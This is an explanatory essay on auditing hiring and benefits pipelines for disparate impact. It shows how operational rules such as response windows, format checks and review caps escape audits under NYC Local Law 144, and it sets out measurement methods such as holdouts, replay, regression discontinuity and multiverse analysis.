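Vendors and employers are unlikely to fix a rule whose effect nobody has measured, and the usual audit doesn't measure that effect. Most audits of hiring software examine one tool, usually the one that scores applicants, using data on the people it scored. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, and puts them through four gates.

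| Gate | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | Left from A | Left from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable format | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Response window | 87% | 63% | 0.72 | 8,265 | 5,670 |
| Review cap | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 4,133 | 2,552 |
| Score | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 827 | 510 |
| Whole pipeline | 8.3% | 5.1% | 0.62 | | |

The pipeline as a whole selects members of group B at 62% of the rate for group A, an impact ratio of 0.62, because three operational rules remove a far larger share of group B before scoring. An auditor who examines only the scoring tool finds an impact ratio of 1.00, which is correct for that tool. Comparing applicants with the final selections would reveal the 0.62 ratio, but not which rules produced it.

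### What New York City requires employers to count

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of this narrow kind. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have had it independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios, for which the law sets no minimum.

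The definitions in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) leave out most operational rules. A candidate is someone who applied "in the format required by the employer", so a person whose file the software couldn't read may not count as a candidate. Software that only converts a résumé from a PDF isn't covered. A covered tool has to make a prediction or classification, and a computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights. A 48-hour timer and a cap on applications meet neither condition. Of the four gates in the example, only the scoring tool would clearly need an audit, and only if the employer uses its score as the sole criterion, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

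The required measure can also fail to show a disparity at the employer's own cut-off. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves with an average of 60, and the standard deviation is 10 in the first group and 8 in the second. The median is 60 and half of each group scores above it, so the audit ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only people who score above 70, it selects 15.9% of the first group and 10.6% of the second, a ratio of 0.67.

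Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with *Null Compliance*, where nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and they vary independently, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one that low.

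Gerchick and colleagues also found that employers could publish audits based largely or entirely on other employers' data. Such an audit can provide little evidence about the employer's own cut-offs or deadlines. Some auditors used invented applicants, and at least one audit used a random number generator to score them.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes, and WilmerHale expects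 it to enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). Even if the city enforced Local Law 144 perfectly, the response window in the example would still go uncounted.

### People who were never "considered"

A federal rule let contractors leave out the people lost at all three of the early gates. In 2005 the U.S. Department of Labor defined an *Internet Applicant*, the kind of online job seeker whose race and sex a federal contractor had to try to record. Employers had begun receiving thousands of online résumés. The department explained that under the old rules, a contractor might have had to ask everyone in a commercial résumé database for their race each time it searched for candidates.

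The definition in eCFR's *§ 60-1.3 Definitions* had four conditions: the person applied online, the contractor considered them for a particular job, their application showed the basic qualifications, and they didn't withdraw. A contractor could refuse to consider applications that didn't follow its standard procedures, which covers the format gate. It could also stop considering applications at a fixed number, which covers the review cap, and treat repeated failure to answer its messages as withdrawal. The U.S. Department of Labor required at least two unanswered inquiries, so missing one 48-hour invitation wasn't enough, but missing both an invitation and a reminder might have been.

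In the example, a contractor that used all three exclusions would have counted 4,133 applicants from group A and 2,552 from group B, and found a ratio of 1.00.

As a safeguard, the rule required any cap or random sample to leave a pool that fairly represented the people who had applied, and officials could compare that pool with the local labour force. Using software to rank people by their qualifications also counted as considering them, so a contractor couldn't use a ranking to shrink the count. Leaving out people who withdrew was reasonable, because someone who has taken another job hasn't been rejected. But officials couldn't tell from a comparison with the labour force who had replied on the third day, and contractors didn't have to keep records of people they had never considered.

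The definition no longer applies. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed it, effective 26 October 2026. The rescission removed both the exclusions and the duty to collect the data, so it doesn't oblige anyone to count the missing applicants, and outsiders may now find it harder to measure the effects of a contractor's early gates.

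### Listing the rules and recording every exit

It is better to start an audit with a list of rules than a list of tools, because a list of tools will lead the auditor only to things somebody already regards as making decisions. For each time limit, format, order and cap, the auditor records the current value, whether the employer chose or inherited it, who can change it, and what happens to a case that fails it. Most of this information is in settings pages and vendors' manuals. Naming the person who can change a rule matters because, without an owner, nobody is responsible for defending or changing it.

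Settings don't show everything a pipeline does, as when Fountain's two-day limit combined with a once-a-day check. *Process mining*, which the Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst helped to develop, reconstructs what a pipeline does from its event log. Each line of the log needs a case number, an event and a time. Software then maps every route that cases took and counts the cases on each.

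Automatic rules are often easy to see in event logs. Recruiters close files at irregular times, so if 2,400 files closed exactly 48 hours after an invitation, a timer closed them. In a benefits office, a process map might show cases that went from "document received" to "denied for missing document". For AI agents, if many attempts all end after 90 minutes, that suggests a time limit. Companies already use process mining widely, but mainly to find delays and skipped steps. Using it to find unintended criteria is still mostly a proposal. The main weakness is that a log contains only what the system recorded, so it can't show whether a letter arrived.

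The next step is to record why each case left the pipeline. A label such as "No Response" isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish late replies from missing ones. A useful record includes the rule that removed the case, the rule's value at the time, how far the case was from meeting it, and whether anyone had judged the case on its merits. For an AI agent, the record would separate wrong answers from timeouts, memory failures and answers the grader couldn't read.

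The system must also keep accepting late replies and recording when they arrive, even after it closes a file. This takes almost no extra work, and several of the methods below depend on it. Software should fill in the reason for closing automatically, since busy staff tend to pick whichever code is quickest. Most systems already store an exit code, but few of these codes are this detailed.

### Measuring each gate

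With complete records, an auditor can calculate a trait's selection differential at every gate by subtracting its average among the cases that reached the gate from its average among those that passed. The average after one gate is the average before the next, so the differentials add up to the differential for the whole pipeline.

In the four-gate example, group B starts as 50% of the applicants. Its share falls to 48.6% after the format check, 40.7% after the response window and 38.2% after the review cap. The scoring tool doesn't change it. The response window accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points lost, so an employer that focused on the scoring tool would miss the causes of the drop.

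The same calculation works for attributes that no discrimination law mentions, such as type of phone, hour of application or number of past jobs. A benefits office could test distance from an office or the language of the notice, and an AI developer could test the length of the answer or the memory an agent needed. But testing many attributes produces false alarms. Forty attributes at four gates make 160 comparisons, and about eight will look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the auditor should check any finding on a new batch of cases.

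Employers and their lawyers have long compared pass rates by race and sex at individual selection steps, and the Black candidates in *Connecticut v. Teal* relied on such a comparison. A wider audit requires data on people who left the pipeline early, who may not have answered any questions about themselves. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined.

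They show how to calculate the possible range. If a group has *n* known members, of whom *s* passed, and *x* applicants belong to no known group, then the group's true pass rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

If a group has 100 known members, 40 of whom passed, and another 50 applicants' groups are unknown, the group's pass rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. The lower figure assumes that all 50 belong to the group and failed, and the higher one that they all belong to it and passed. If the best-performing group passes at 40%, the ratio of this group's rate to that one could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the New York audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

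### Testing whether a rule is the cause

Group B may lose candidates at the response window because its members applied for jobs whose recruiters send invitations on Friday evenings, rather than because they typically reply slowly. To find the cause, the auditor has to change the rule or find cases where it changed by chance.

| Method | Data needed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the rule for a random share of cases | A random draw, and outcomes for everyone | Common in online business; rare for deadlines in hiring and benefits |
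| Replay logged cases under another limit | Exact times or stored answers, including late ones | Common in software testing; mostly a proposal for hiring and benefits |
| Compare cases just either side of a deadline | Arrival times and later outcomes | Standard in economics |
| Randomise the order | Each case's position and outcome | Used for reading lists and in tests of AI models |
| Send matched applications | Pairs that differ in one respect, and the replies | Standard for race and sex; rare for timing |

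**Relaxing a rule at random.** The auditor applies a looser rule to a random share of cases, called a *holdout*. Suppose the employer in the scheduling example extends the window from 48 hours to 120 for a tenth of its 1,000 applicants. About 50 members of the slow group get the extra time, and their pass rate should rise from 63% to 92%, with a margin of error of about nine points. That difference is enough to show that the window affects who passes. Similarly, some lenders approve a few applicants below their usual cut-off to see whether they repay.

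A benefits office could continue payments to a random one in 20 of the people who don't reply, then contact them to estimate the share who still qualify. Nobody would be worse off than before, although the law may require the office to treat everyone alike. An AI developer could give a random 5% of rollouts four times the usual time limit, which would add at most 15% to total running time. Terminal-Bench's maintainers did something similar when they calibrated their time limits. Ordinary software should draw the random sample, since an AI agent may pick cases by their identifiers.

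The main weakness is that people in the holdout may compete with everyone else for the same places. In the four-gate example, suppose a pilot gives a few members of group B 120 hours, so that 92% of them pass the response window instead of 63%. Their chance of passing the whole pipeline rises from 5.1% to 7.4%. If the employer then gives everyone 120 hours, recruiters still have time for only about 6,700 applications, so the cap rejects a larger share of both groups. If the cap still favours group A to the same extent, group B's chance ends up at 5.9%, a smaller gain than in the pilot, and group A's falls from 8.3% to 7.5%. Randomly choosing which job postings get the new rule, rather than which applicants, would avoid the problem, but the employer would need many postings.

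If the logs include exact reply times, an auditor can replay past cases to work out who would have passed with a reply window of 24, 72 or 120 hours, without affecting real applicants. Windows shorter than the original are easy to replay, but longer ones require the late replies, which many systems throw away.

A state could audit its benefits renewals by rerunning last year's cases with each person tested separately and counting the children who would have kept their insurance. This could expose errors like the household fault of 2023. A developer testing an AI model can run its stored answers through a more tolerant parser and count how many marks change. This is close to an exact test, because changing the parser doesn't change the stored answers.

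However, people adjust to the deadline they are given. Some of those who replied in the fortieth hour would take longer if they had five days. An AI agent that knows its time limit may also choose a different method when the limit changes. Replaying its old attempts would then give the wrong answer, and the developer would have to run the agent again.

**Comparing cases near a deadline.** Someone whose form arrives a day late is probably much like someone whose form arrives a day early, but only the late one loses the benefit. Economists call this comparison *regression discontinuity*. Medicaid offices already have suitable data because they accept late renewal forms for 90 days. If they find as many eligible people among forms from the first few late days as among forms from the last few days before the deadline, the deadline isn't separating eligible from ineligible people, at least near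 the cut-off. An employer could make the same comparison by also interviewing people who reply a few hours late.

The method fails if people near the deadline sort themselves onto one side of it. Organised people may hurry to send a form on the last day, especially if they get a reminder the day before, so a pile-up of forms just before the deadline is a warning sign. The result also applies only to people close to the deadline, because someone who replies three weeks late may be in a very different situation.

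**Randomising order.** An auditor can test whether position in a list affects outcomes by having software shuffle the list. Any consistent link between position and outcome then comes from the position itself. Employers can do this with applications, and AI developers with lists of tools. San Francisco's rotating interview dates shuffled benefit cases in almost the same way, although nobody planned an experiment. Shuffling measures the average effect of being late in the list, but it doesn't identify which individual decisions were wrong.

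**Matched applications.** In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. An auditor could test operational rules the same way, by inventing two equally good applicants, one who replies after 40 hours and one after 56, or by submitting the same CV in one column and in two. Chen and Xiao tested layout this way, but on language models in a laboratory instead of real employers.

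The samples need to be large. If one version gets a call 10% of the time and the other 7%, the auditor needs about 1,350 applications of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Invented applicants waste recruiters' time. They also can't attend interviews, so the method mostly tests early gates. Nobody should send false claims to a benefits office, but the office can run invented cases through a copy of its own system. An AI developer can give a grader the same correct solution in several formats, which takes minutes.

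### Trying many combinations of choices

Testing one rule at a time can miss effects that appear only when rules combine. *Multiverse analysis* reruns a system under many combinations of reasonable alternative choices. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced the term in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016) for use on psychology experiments whose results could depend on how researchers cleaned the data.

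Suppose an employer could have chosen any of three response windows, two parsers, two sort orders and two times of day for its automatic check. That makes 24 versions of the pipeline. The auditor runs the same applicants through each version and counts how often each person passes. These choices have little effect on applicants who pass in all 24 versions or fail in all 24. An applicant who passes in 11 was accepted or rejected largely because of settings that have nothing to do with the job. The auditor can then change one setting at a time across the 24 versions to see which setting changes the most outcomes.

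The result is useful even when no group does worse than another. If half of the successful applicants would have failed under an equally sensible set of rules, the employer learns that its shortlist is less meaningful than it looks. A benefits office could vary the notice period, the databases it checks and the way it groups households. An AI developer could run a benchmark with two memory caps, three time limits and two harnesses, and report the range of scores from the 12 runs instead of a single score.

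*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applies the method to a machine learning model that predicts who has public health insurance, and shows that choices about how to evaluate the model can greatly change its fairness measures. Using the method on a working hiring or benefits pipeline is still mostly a proposal.

Testing a pipeline under alternative rules requires everything that replay does, plus a copy of the pipeline whose settings the auditor can change. Ten rules with three options each already produce 59,049 versions. An auditor can run a random sample of them, but someone must still decide which options are reasonable. The pipeline will look arbitrary if they include absurd options, and stable if they leave out reasonable ones that change the outcomes.

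### Fair gates in an unfair pipeline

An employer might test each gate separately, find nothing wrong, and still have an unfair pipeline. Suppose a format check and a response window each pass half of group A and half of group B when tested on all applicants. In group A, the people with readable files are also the ones who reply quickly, perhaps because both depend on having a computer at home. In group B, the two are unrelated. Half of group A then gets through both gates but only a quarter of group B, a ratio of 0.50. An auditor would notice this by testing the response window only on people who had passed the format check. The window would pass all of them in group A but only half in group B.

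Measuring each gate in its place solves that problem but doesn't show how small gaps accumulate across gates. If the employer in the four-gate example lengthens its response window to 120 hours, the impact ratio at that gate rises from 0.72 to 0.92. Every gate is then above four-fifths, but the ratio for the whole pipeline is 0.79. An audit therefore needs the impact ratio for each gate and for the whole pipeline.

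Under *Teal*, correcting a low overall ratio at the end of the pipeline wouldn't excuse the losses at the response window. In the toy example by Bower and colleagues, tripling the minority's relative chance produces the same expected number of hires whether it happens at the interview stage or the hiring stage. But they point out that if an early stage leaves only one or two members of a group, even hiring all of them may not be enough.

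Equal pass rates at a late gate can also hide bias, because the earlier gates changed who arrived. Arbuzov shows that a gap in quality between two groups at a gate doesn't by itself reveal bias if the groups differ in average quality. The same is true of pass rates. If the group B members who survive the first three gates are better than the group A survivors, a fair scoring tool should pass a larger share of them, so a 20% pass rate for both groups would be a sign of bias.

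### Unknown outcomes, small samples and cost

An employer usually can't know how well the people it excluded would have done the job. Its records may show that the response window removed 3,330 members of group B, but not how many of them would have been good employees. The employer can find out only by letting some of them continue as a holdout, or by following up with people who left. An AI developer can find out more easily, because it can rerun a stopped attempt with more time.

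Fewer applicants also remain at each later stage, which makes estimates there less precise. If the employer in the example had received only 500 applications from each group, it would have selected about 41 people from A and 26 from B. The overall ratio would still be 0.62, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.38 to 1.00. At the response window, where hundreds of people remain, the interval would be 0.67 to 0.78. An auditor with little data can therefore often measure the effect of an early rule more precisely than the final outcome. The scoring tool's ratio of 1.00 would have an interval of 0.64 to 1.55, so the tool could still favor either group.

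Small employers may never have enough cases, but a vendor could combine the records of many customers that use the same setting. It would have to analyze customers with different settings separately, or it would repeat the problem with New York's pooled audits. Collecting more data also raises a privacy concern, because applicants may not want an employer to store their race, disability or reply times for years.

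An auditor can decide which rules to test first partly by how much work it would take to relax them. In the example, the review cap removes 7,251 people, more than the response window does, but reviewing all of them at five minutes each would take recruiters about 600 hours. Lengthening the 48-hour response window would require no extra reviewing if the cap stayed the same, and the window accounts for about two-thirds of group B's lost share. The employer should probably test the window first.
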